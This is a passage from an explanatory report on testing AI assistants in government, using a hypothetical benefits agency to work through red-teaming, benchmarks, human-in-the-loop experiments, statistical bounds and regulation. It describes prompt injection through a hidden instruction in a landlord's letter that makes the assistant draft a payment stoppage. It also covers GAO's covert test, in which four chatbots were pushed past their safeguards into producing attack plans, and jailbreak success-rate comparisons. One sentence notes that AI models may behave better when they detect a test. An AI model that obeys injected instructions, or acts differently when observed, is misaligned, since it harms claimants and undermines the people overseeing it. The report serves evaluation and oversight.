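The pilot showed that one organisation can run all three tests with a common interface and judge the dialogues by the same criteria, but not that an application that protects the plot of a television series will also protect other information. Reva Schwartz, who led the programme in 2024, told AFCEA's *On Point* that ARIA was designed for research, not for oversight or certification. An agency that treated a low score as permission to launch would be using it for a purpose NIST had ruled out.

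The travel task is the most convincing of the three because it tests the actual risk with less serious consequences. A chatbot that invents a train from San Diego to Honolulu makes the same kind of mistake as one that invents a tax exemption. But most people know there is no railway to Hawaii, while few know the tax rules, so the travel task may underestimate how many people would believe a false answer from a government chatbot.

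Spoilers are a weaker substitute for confidential information. A language model has probably learned the plots of famous series from its training data, so a developer has to stop it from revealing them. A claimant's address is in a database, and ordinary access controls can keep it from reaching the model. Dangerous knowledge differs from spoilers in another way, because AI companies specifically train their models to refuse questions about weapons. A model could reveal spoilers freely and still refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, or do the reverse. Volunteers trying to elicit spoilers also have less time and motivation than a foreign intelligence service.

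Meal planning is the least convincing stand-in for real risks. A recipe that includes walnuts against a user's instructions shows that the application ignored that user, but not that it serves one group worse than another. To show that, testers would have to make equivalent requests on behalf of different groups and compare failure rates, as the benefits agency plans to do with its pairs of claim files. Red-teamers could ask for kosher or halal meals, which comes closer, but 19 field testers are too few to compare groups in ordinary use. The draft plan also listed poorer performance in languages other than English as a risk the task stood for, but NIST conducted the whole pilot in English.

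All three tasks also lacked consequences. Testers only stated how likely they were to eat the meal or take the trip, and didn't have to do either. A person with a severe allergy may check a recipe more carefully before cooking it than before rating it. An official with a long queue may check less carefully than a volunteer who has agreed to help NIST for an hour. The pilot's ratings can't measure either difference.

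NIST could test its substitute tasks by giving the same models a harmless task and the serious task it represents, in a closed environment. The spoiler task would be an easy way to screen models only if those that leak the most spoilers also leak the most invented personal records. Other researchers could recheck the annotations if they had the dialogues. NIST planned to anonymise and release these, but the programme's resource list, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, does not include them. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run this kind of evaluation themselves.

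An organisation that follows the ARIA approach doesn't have to copy its tasks. Harmless substitutes are most useful when the real content would be dangerous even in a test, or when a public body wants to examine many applications with different purposes. The benefits agency can more simply apply the three kinds of test to the work its assistant will actually do, rather than to a substitute task about television. Its simulated environment already contains fictional claimants, so red-teamers can try to obtain their addresses and caseworkers can decide their claims without harming anyone.

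## What the results can and cannot show

Suppose the benefits agency's red team hides an instruction in a landlord's letter, and the assistant drafts a decision to stop the tenant's payments. A second tester repeats the attack and gets the same draft. The agency now knows that this failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in live use or whether any claimant would lose money because of it.

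One reproduced example proves only that a failure is possible. To show that it is frequent, the agency has to count failures in a known number of trials that resemble real use. To show that it is harmful, the agency has to find out whether a caseworker signs the draft, whether the payment stops, and what the claimant goes without until someone corrects the mistake.

A system that misspelt a street name in half of its summaries would fail often but do little harm, while giving a violent man his former partner's address even once could be disastrous. People misread test results when they take evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, a newspaper may report a single successful attack as if such attacks happened every day, and a supplier may present a test with no failures as proof that its product is safe.

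### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the assistant drafts decisions on 1,000 files and none of them wrongly stops a payment. The true failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare failure can easily not occur in 1,000 files. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

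The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 clean files, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean.

The agency's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. Because the tolerance covers the assistant and the caseworkers together, every trial must include a caseworker's decision. At 20 files a day, the trials would take about 1,500 working days.

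A system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 meets the limit but would probably fail this test. It would produce three wrongful stoppages on average in 30,000 decisions, and none only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of producing none, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 134,000. The agency could also allow one wrongful stoppage, but the bound would then be about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need about 47,000 decisions.

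Testing the software and the staff separately takes less of caseworkers' time than testing them together. The test plan allows a wrong draft in 1 in 1,000 cases. A run of 3,000 files with no wrong drafts can confirm that the assistant meets this limit, and it takes none of the caseworkers' time. An experiment with planted errors can then measure what share of wrong drafts caseworkers sign. Multiplying the upper bounds on these two rates gives an upper bound on how often caseworkers will sign a wrong draft. But each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10%. The multiplication also assumes that caseworkers spot the assistant's real mistakes as readily as planted ones. If the few mistakes a good assistant makes are subtle, caseworkers may sign more of them.

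The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are independent and representative. Suppose a language model produced 30,000 test files by changing the names and dates in 300 templates. The assistant might get all 100 versions of a template right or all of them wrong, in which case the test would be little more informative than 300 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 1%, 100 times the agency's tolerance.

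### What repeated attempts achieve

An attack that rarely works can still be a significant risk if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
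|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The risk depends on how often an attacker can try. An estranged husband who keeps reporting changes in his wife's circumstances may soon make a caseworker suspicious, but a fraud ring with 1,000 false identities can try 1,000 times before anyone sees a pattern.

An average success rate does not show how much an attacker gains by repeating an attack. Suppose a bribed caseworker tries to get the addresses of 100 claimants from an AI assistant. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success whichever address he asks for, 100 attempts per claimant will get him about 63 addresses. If the assistant always reveals one address and never reveals the other 99, the average is still 1%, but he gets only one address however often he tries. The red team can distinguish these cases only if it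 records the results for each goal separately, which here means for each address.

### Why red-team attempts do not give a failure rate

The benefits agency's red team planned 520 attempts. Even if none succeeded, the 3/*n* rule could not be used to put an upper limit of 0.6% on the system's failure rate, because red-team attempts are neither independent nor representative.

Testers learn from each reply, adjust their next attempt and borrow tricks from colleagues, so their attempts are not independent. The 520 attempts consist of 40 for each of 13 combinations of threat and attack type. In the extreme case, where all 40 attempts in each combination are variations on one idea and succeed or fail together, the 520 attempts would be equivalent to only 13 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to over 20%.

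Testers also choose attacks that they expect to work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. More complex risks may not be tested at all. The success rate can therefore be high because of a single weak spot or low because testers ran out of ideas.

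The red-team attempts also don't resemble the agency's ordinary post, in which hardly any letters contain hidden instructions. The number of successful attacks in live use depends partly on how many people attack. No test before launch can measure how many will, and the number could rise sharply as soon as someone publishes a method that works.

### When two success rates are comparable

An agency that is choosing between two products may want to compare their attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. The researchers, all from Microsoft, treat a success rate as an estimate of a wider quantity, the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves its goal. They consider a comparison meaningful if it meets two conditions:

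- *Conceptual coherence* means that the two tests estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- *Measurement validity* means that each test measures its quantity accurately.

They explain the first condition with a medical example. If more patients survive for two years with a new treatment than survive for three years with the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better.

One study tested two methods of getting Meta's Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests, and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, but generated only one response with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 responses is 98%. Much of the new method's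 lead may therefore come from the extra attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending undisguised harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model. They generated 50 responses per request, using a setting that makes the answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had compared 17 elaborate attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts each, and the best had reached 88% on this model. The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies judged success differently. Still, anyone who presents a new attack method should first show that it works better than repeating the same request 50 times.

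Errors in judging the responses can also make equally safe products look different. Suppose two products each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and a language model judges them. For product A, the judge recognises 38 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, which gives a measured attack success rate of 46%. For product B, it recognises 45 harmful responses and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, which gives 60%. The judge classifies 80 of the 100 responses correctly in both cases, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem.

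A test can also count answers to harmless questions as failures. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten requests about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Differences in how tests are run could mislead an agency choosing between products. In the agent-hijacking tests, the same attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If one supplier reported the attack success rate for one attempt and its competitor reported the rate for 25, the agency might reject the safer product. Similarly, the meal planner in NIST's ARIA pilot looked riskier than the other applications in one kind of test but not in another, partly because the tests used different questions.

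Even a fair comparison may not produce a single ranking. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for attacks with a single prompt, and 7.9% to 88.3% for attacks that continued over several messages. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack. An agency should therefore compare models on the kind of attack in its own threat model. At the benefits agency, for example, an attack over several messages could come from a bribed caseworker but not from a stranger who sends a letter.

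Before relying on a supplier's figure, the agency should ask how many attempts the testers made per goal, what they counted as success, and how often the judge was wrong about that product. These questions matter less when a red team is only looking for weaknesses to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such work can provide an "existence proof" without measuring anything.

### What GAO's covert test proves

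The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok is an existence proof. GAO chose its two attack scenarios in discussions with experts and identified the four most-used platforms from usage statistics.

All four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. It then agreed with experts on which parts of the plans it could safely check, and concluded after research, surveillance and interviews that the information was viable. The plans did contain some errors about the sites, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

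GAO ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Getting past the safeguards even once proves that they can fail, so they cannot be relied on to stop every persistent user of these versions.

The test provides very little information about how often attempts would succeed. A single success in a single trial is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even if the four platforms counted as four independent trials of the same product, the lower bound would be only 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because each was tested in only one of the two scenarios.

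Whether the platforms make an attack more likely depends on their uplift, meaning how much they add to what an attacker could do without AI. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that difference would have required a comparison group working without AI, and GAO's summary of its method does not describe one. Still, because the plans were checked, the finding is more serious than a count of forbidden replies, some of which might have been useless to an attacker.

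The companies' replies do not refute the main finding. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four told GAO that they had taken steps since the test to improve their models and safeguards.

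Google is right that a test result applies to a particular version, but only another test that includes newly written attacks can show whether a later version does better. Anthropic's reply illustrates a drawback of GAO's decision to withhold details to prevent misuse, which is that the public cannot reproduce the test. GAO did share its findings with the companies on request. A government testing centre could repeat the test in confidence, providing independent confirmation without helping attackers.

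### The "security theater" debate

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies or regulators present it as an answer to every risk. Security theater makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

They reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON and the tests of GPT-4, and found that the exercises had little in common. Their goals, their testers and the testers' access to the model all differed. Most defined the threat vaguely, for example as "harmful" behaviour. The organisers published specific examples of what the testers had found in only three cases, and only one team released its full set of 38,961 attacks. If a company says only that it has red-teamed a product, the public therefore learns very little about what the company tested or whether it fixed anything.

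Feffer and colleagues concede that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Their review relies on public documents, so it cannot show how good the unpublished work was. They offer a list of questions for organisers to answer and do not propose abandoning red-teaming. The questions include which version of the system they are testing, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing problems.

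Practitioners partly answer the criticism, though not directly. Microsoft's red team aims only to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and does not promise safety. Chouldechova and colleagues, also from Microsoft, value red-teaming for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for.

The best evidence for the practitioners' view is that companies have changed their products because of what testers found. CyberScoop reported that government red-teamers working with Anthropic found a way around Claude's safeguards so serious that the company restructured its whole safeguard system instead of trying to patch it. An exercise done purely for show would not have led to that change, but the episode doesn't show how much harder the new system is to attack.

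Red-teaming can find serious flaws and still provide little basis for a public claim that a product is safe. An agency can ask whether the result of its exercise could change or delay the launch. If nobody has set a pass mark or reserved money for repairs, the exercise will mostly serve to reassure people. Other agencies also can't use a report that stays unpublished, as the report on the CAMLIS exercise did.

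### From the test to live use

A sound test result describes one version of a system with certain users in certain conditions. Live results can be very different. In the Home Office's pilot of AI summaries for asylum cases, specialists rejected 9% of the summaries, but in live use 22% of those checked failed (45 of 203). The margin of error on the live figure is about 6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool may have performed worse on live cases, but the checkers may also have been stricter or have picked doubtful summaries to check.

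A result can become out of date as soon as the model changes. Even if the new version makes fewer mistakes, wrongful stoppages can rise because caseworkers check its drafts less carefully, as in the example of the decision letters. A benchmark is easy to repeat after each update, but it would miss this problem, and an experiment with caseworkers takes much longer to repeat.

The people who use a system may also differ from those who tested it. Suppose a public chatbot gives wrong answers to 1% of questions in fluent English and 8% of questions in poor English. If 5% of the test questions are in poor English, the overall error rate is about 1.4%. If the share in live use is 30%, the rate is 3.1%. Testers can correct for this if they report the error rate for each group and the agency knows how much each group uses the system, but not if a group was missing from the test.

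Some social harms are too small or too slow to detect in any test before launch. An assistant might recommend extra checks for 10.5% of claimants in one district and 10% in another. To detect that difference reliably, the agency would need about 58,000 cases from each district, by the standard sample-size formula. Its records could contain that many after a year, but by then thousands of claimants would have undergone the extra checks. The agency also couldn't tell from the records whether the assistant caused the difference or the districts had different kinds of claims.

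Other harms may take years to appear. Caseworkers may forget rules they no longer have to look up, and people wrongly refused benefits may stop applying. A red team cannot reproduce either effect in three weeks. A phased launch can reveal such changes only while some offices still don't have the assistant and can serve as a comparison.

Officials may also behave differently when they know they are being observed. For example, if caseworkers spend 18 minutes on a file during the experiment but only 8 minutes a month later, the agency has little reason to trust the experiment's estimate of how many wrong drafts they sign. AI models may likewise behave better when they detect a test than they would in live use.

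### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. Officials presented it at a panel in March 2024 as a safe and thoughtful way to inform businesses, as The Markup (2024) reported from a recording. But reporters from The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it that year and got answers that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both illegal in the city. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

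Mayor Eric Adams defended leaving users to find such problems. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said (Fortune, 2024). This way, members of the public do the testing without having agreed to it, and a business owner who trusts a wrong answer may have to pay a fine.

The city does not appear to have published any results from tests before the launch, so readers can only compare the failures with the officials' assurances. The reporters found the errors by asking ordinary questions about the rules the chatbot was supposed to explain, which required no special skills or live data. A list of 50 questions about wages, tips, rents and payments, with answers checked by a lawyer, would probably have revealed several of the same errors before any business owner saw them.

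The city later improved some answers, appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer, and added a warning not to treat the responses as legal advice. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot to all city services, so a thorough test on business questions would no longer have covered everything it did. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in its test phase and did not consistently give accurate answers. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

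The reporters' examples proved that the chatbot could give unlawful advice. They cannot be used to estimate its error rate, because the reporters did not draw their questions at random from those that business owners asked. It is also unclear whether any employer took workers' tips because the chatbot said it was legal.

### Which method answers which question

The table includes checks of live use, because some questions have no answer before launch.

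| Question | Red-teaming | Benchmark | Human-in-the-loop experiment | Checks of live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | Yes, one reproduced example proves it | Yes, if a test question triggers it | Yes, if it occurs in a test case | Yes, but someone may already have suffered harm |
| Can we rule this failure out? | No | No, a clean result only gives an upper bound | No, a clean result only gives an upper bound | No |
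| How often does the software fail in ordinary work? | Cannot tell | Can estimate it if the questions resemble real cases | Cannot tell if researchers choose how many errors to plant | Can estimate it from a random sample |
| Could a determined attacker succeed? | Can show it for a stated level of skill, access and number of attempts | Can show it for known attacks only | Only if the experiment includes attacks | Can reveal only the attacks that someone notices |
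| Do staff catch wrong drafts? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Can measure it for similar staff and conditions | Can estimate it if specialists recheck signed decisions |
| Is one product safer than another? | Only with the same goals, attempts and rules for success | Yes, for the risks the questions cover | Yes, if researchers randomly assign the products | Only if users and tasks are similar |
| Does long-term use harm people? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Only if it runs long enough | Can show some harms if there is a comparison group |

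## From test results to a decision on deployment

Suppose the benefits agency has finished its tests. The assistant wrongly drafts a stoppage in 1 in 1,000 cases, as the plan allows. But in the experiment, caseworkers signed 25% of these drafts, and the plan allowed only 10%. With 200,000 cases a year, that means about 50 wrongful stoppages a year, more than the 20 the agency said it would tolerate. The red team has also confirmed nine weaknesses, and someone now has to decide whether to launch the assistant.

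### Repair, restrict, accept or refuse

The agency first ranks the red team's findings and the experiment's results in a single list, because the same developers and managers must deal with both. Hidden instructions that stop a payment come first, because the plan allows none. The caseworkers' signing rate comes next, and problems such as an impolite summary are less urgent.

The agency can improve the drafts or the checking. If caseworkers keep signing a quarter of the wrong drafts, developers will have to reduce wrong drafts to 1 in 2,500 cases to get back to 20 wrongful stoppages a year. By the 3/*n* rule, a retest would need 7,500 files without a wrongful stoppage to confirm that rate. Alternatively, a second caseworker could check every stoppage. If she also signs a quarter of the wrong drafts, about 12 wrongful stoppages a year will get past both caseworkers. However, she reads the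 same persuasive draft and may trust her colleague's signature, so the agency should test caseworkers in pairs before it relies on this figure.

If repairs are not enough, the agency can restrict how the assistant is used. The assistant might summarise files and draft decisions to continue a payment, while caseworkers write every decision to stop one themselves. The restricted version needs its own test, because a summary that leaves out a carers' exemption can still lead a caseworker to the wrong decision.

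Some risk will remain. A senior official then either refuses deployment or accepts the risk in writing. A useful acceptance states:

- the version of the system and the uses it covers
- the known failures, with their estimated rates and upper bounds
- who will bear the harm and how they can get a mistake corrected
- the date on which the acceptance expires
- the results that would end the deployment sooner

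### Who tests and who signs

The person who approves deployment should be accountable for what happens to claimants and have the power to stop the launch. A project manager whose next job depends on launching on time is a poor choice, and so is the supplier. The testers should not report to the project manager either, because people who built the assistant have reasons to call a failure minor. Independent testers take longer to understand the system, so the agency can let developers explain it to them, but not choose the tests or edit the report.

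### What American agencies must do

The main American rules are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on whether someone continues to receive benefits.

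Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model can send the system questions and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results. OMB does not mention red-teaming, and it lists usability testing, in which staff watch people use the system, only as one suggested way to get feedback from the public. An agency could argue that a benchmark meets the duty, but a strict reader could reply that if caseworkers sign every decision, a test without them does not reflect real outcomes.

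The agency must also write an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. This review is weaker than independent testing because the reviewer need not run any tests. OMB also wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the programme's results, who knows the work but often also wants the system to launch.

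Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them. The memorandum binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot enforce it.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The older memorandum set minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety, including tests in the intended real-world context. It encouraged but did not require agencies to ask for red-team results when they bought generative AI.

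### Ways around the duty to test

An agency avoids the duty if it concludes that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants are not high-impact. It reasoned that the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job even if a person makes the decision.

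OPM's reasoning is sound if officials review independently. A human-in-the-loop experiment measures whether they do, but the exemption removes the duty to test. The Los Angeles caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions, even on easy questions. OMB notes that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency that wants to use the exemption should first show that its staff catch planted errors.

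Agencies can also avoid the duty through a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow.

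The Department of Homeland Security went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, even its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that these waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and require no notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the testing duties, but those conditions offer less protection for bans that the department wrote itself.

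Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot is often the best way to observe real use, but OMB sets no maximum size or length, and a pilot that covers half the country for two years is in effect a deployment without the required tests.

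### Testing when an agency buys a model

A General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause for language models became mandatory for the agency's new contracts on 19 October 2026. On request, suppliers must provide documentation and testing methods tied to the administration's "unbiased AI principles". The government also reserves the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Testers would have the same problem, because they need a definition of the phrase to set a pass mark.

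These provisions give a buyer access to some evidence, but they are mainly about political bias and do not require anyone to red-team the product or try it out with staff. The benefits agency would have to use its own contract to require the supplier to share red-team findings, announce model changes in advance and keep the old version available during a retest.

The agreement that GSA signed in March 2026 with NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, could help with the tests themselves. The centre helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real federal workflows on the USAi platform. According to GSA, the two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists tools for measuring performance after deployment.

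The agreement leaves the hardest work to the agency, which still has to set its limit on wrongful stoppages, test the assistant with its own caseworkers and formally accept the risk. The announcements also do not give the centre any power to block a purchase.

### Defence systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, for which OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version of that directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt. US law defines operational testing of weapons as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the weapons suit "typical military users". Together, these rules come closer than M-25-21 to requiring both red-teaming and trials with users.

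But they were written for weapons. Software that ranks targets or drafts plans for a human commander can be just as deadly without being an autonomous weapon. Recent instructions have focused on other matters. In June 2026 the president urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon told its buyers how to follow his directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

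A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026, shows how much can depend on the people who check such software. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting system Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the data, the software or the human review failed, or which test might have revealed the problem.

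### Europe and Canada

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it decides whether people receive or lose essential public benefits. The supplier must test such a system before it goes into use, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This requirement resembles the benefits agency's use of pass marks, and M-25-21 has no equivalent. The supplier must also make the system resistant to attack and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. But the Act does not require the supplier to measure how often those people miss the system's errors, and trials in real-world conditions are optional.

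A public body that buys a high-risk system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. It must then monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. It does not have to repeat the supplier's tests, so it may never learn how the system performs with its own staff. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or do not materially influence a decision, which raises the same problem as the American "principal basis" test.

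The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, and gave systems already in use by public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions. An agency should confirm the current date in the consolidated text before planning around it.

The Act requires red-teaming, under the name "adversarial testing", for the most powerful general-purpose models. This duty has applied to the companies that develop these models since 2 August 2025, but it does not cover the assistants that agencies build with them.

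Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so an agency cannot avoid it by having a person sign off on decisions. The agency fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. It must test the system for unintended bias before launch and, from the second level up, have it reviewed by outside experts or other qualified peers. At the two highest levels a person must make the final decision, and at the highest the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system. Systems that could do more harm thus need more senior approval, whereas OMB delegates approval to the lowest appropriate level.

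| Rules | Who must test before use | Red-teaming required? | Trial with users required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency | No | No |
| US, autonomous weapons | The armed forces | In effect, through tests against adaptive adversaries | In effect, through realistic operational tests |
| EU, high-risk systems | The supplier | No, but the system must resist attacks | No |
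| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Yes | No |
| Canada, automated decisions | The agency, for bias | No | No |

An agency in any of these places could therefore meet its legal duties for a benefits assistant without measuring how many wrong drafts its caseworkers sign. Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps.

### When there are too few people to check

All these rules rely heavily on human oversight, which requires staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left too few people. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges, well-protected networks and continuous monitoring. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping people in the loop, arguing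 that someone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports both remarks.

Rojas has a point about the workload. If caseworkers at the benefits agency spend 20 minutes on each of 200,000 drafts a year, they need about 67,000 hours, or more than 40 full-time staff. If cuts leave only 17 staff, each draft gets about eight minutes. The agency can still tell the public that a person makes every decision, but its experiment tested people who had 20 minutes per draft, so the results may not apply to people who have eight.

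Phogat's remedy works better for some kinds of work than for others. Minimal privileges limit what a hijacked agent can reach, and network monitoring can reveal an intrusion, but neither detects a well-written letter that wrongly stops someone's income. Without caseworkers to check the drafts, all 200 wrong ones a year would take effect, ten times the limit. Phogat is right that the agency remains responsible, but its officials still need time to read the files.

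The agency could instead concentrate its staff on the drafts where mistakes do the most harm. If 5% of drafts stop a payment, checking each of these 10,000 drafts for a full 20 minutes would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time staff. Staff could check the other drafts more quickly. The agency would have to test this too, since a draft that continues a payment at too low a rate also harms the claimant. If it cannot provide enough checking to stay within its limit, it should restrict the assistant or not deploy it.

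### Monitoring and retesting

OMB requires agencies to keep monitoring high-impact AI for harm, for changes to the system and for changes in how people use it. It does not specify how often. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by NIST as AI 800-4, show how unsettled the practice is. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. Their six categories of monitoring can serve as a checklist for the benefits agency:

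| Category | What the benefits agency could check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether specialists agree with a random sample of signed stoppages |
| Operations | How often the assistant is slow or unavailable |
| Human factors | How long caseworkers spend on a draft and how often they change it |
| Security | Whether uploaded letters contain hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Whether decision letters give the reasons the law requires |
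| Large-scale impacts | Whether claimants fare worse in offices that use the assistant |

Workshop participants talked about human factors more than the research literature does, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also wanted to know what baseline to compare results with, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and how often to re-evaluate. The field has not agreed on these questions. Reliable correct answers to check a system against often arrive late or cost too much, and the people who reply to user surveys tend to be unhappy ones. Human reviewers may also fail to keep up as use of a system spreads.

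An agency can still choose a trigger for pausing the assistant that suits its own limit. The benefits agency tolerates 20 wrongful stoppages out of 10,000 a year, or 0.2%. If a specialist rechecks 400 random stoppages a month, which takes about 133 hours, she will find fewer than one wrongful stoppage a month on average at the tolerated rate. If the agency pauses the assistant whenever she finds three or more, it will have a false alarm in about one month in 20 at that rate. If the true rate rises fivefold, the agency has about a 76% chance of detecting the rise in the first month. A lower threshold would detect problems sooner but interrupt the work more often.

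An agency should retest after some events without waiting for the figures. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. For the benefits agency, such changes would include a new model, new standing instructions, a new type of uploaded document, a second benefit programme or a large cut in staff. The publication of a new attack should also trigger a retest, even if nothing in the agency has changed.

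The agency should choose each retest according to what has changed. After a model update, it can rerun its automatic tests within a day, then call in the red team. A staff cut leaves the software unchanged but gives caseworkers less time for each file, so the agency should repeat the experiment with planted errors under the new time limit. While it waits for results, the agency should be able to return to the old model or to unaided work, and one named official should have the authority to order this without asking the project team.

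## Standards for testing generative AI

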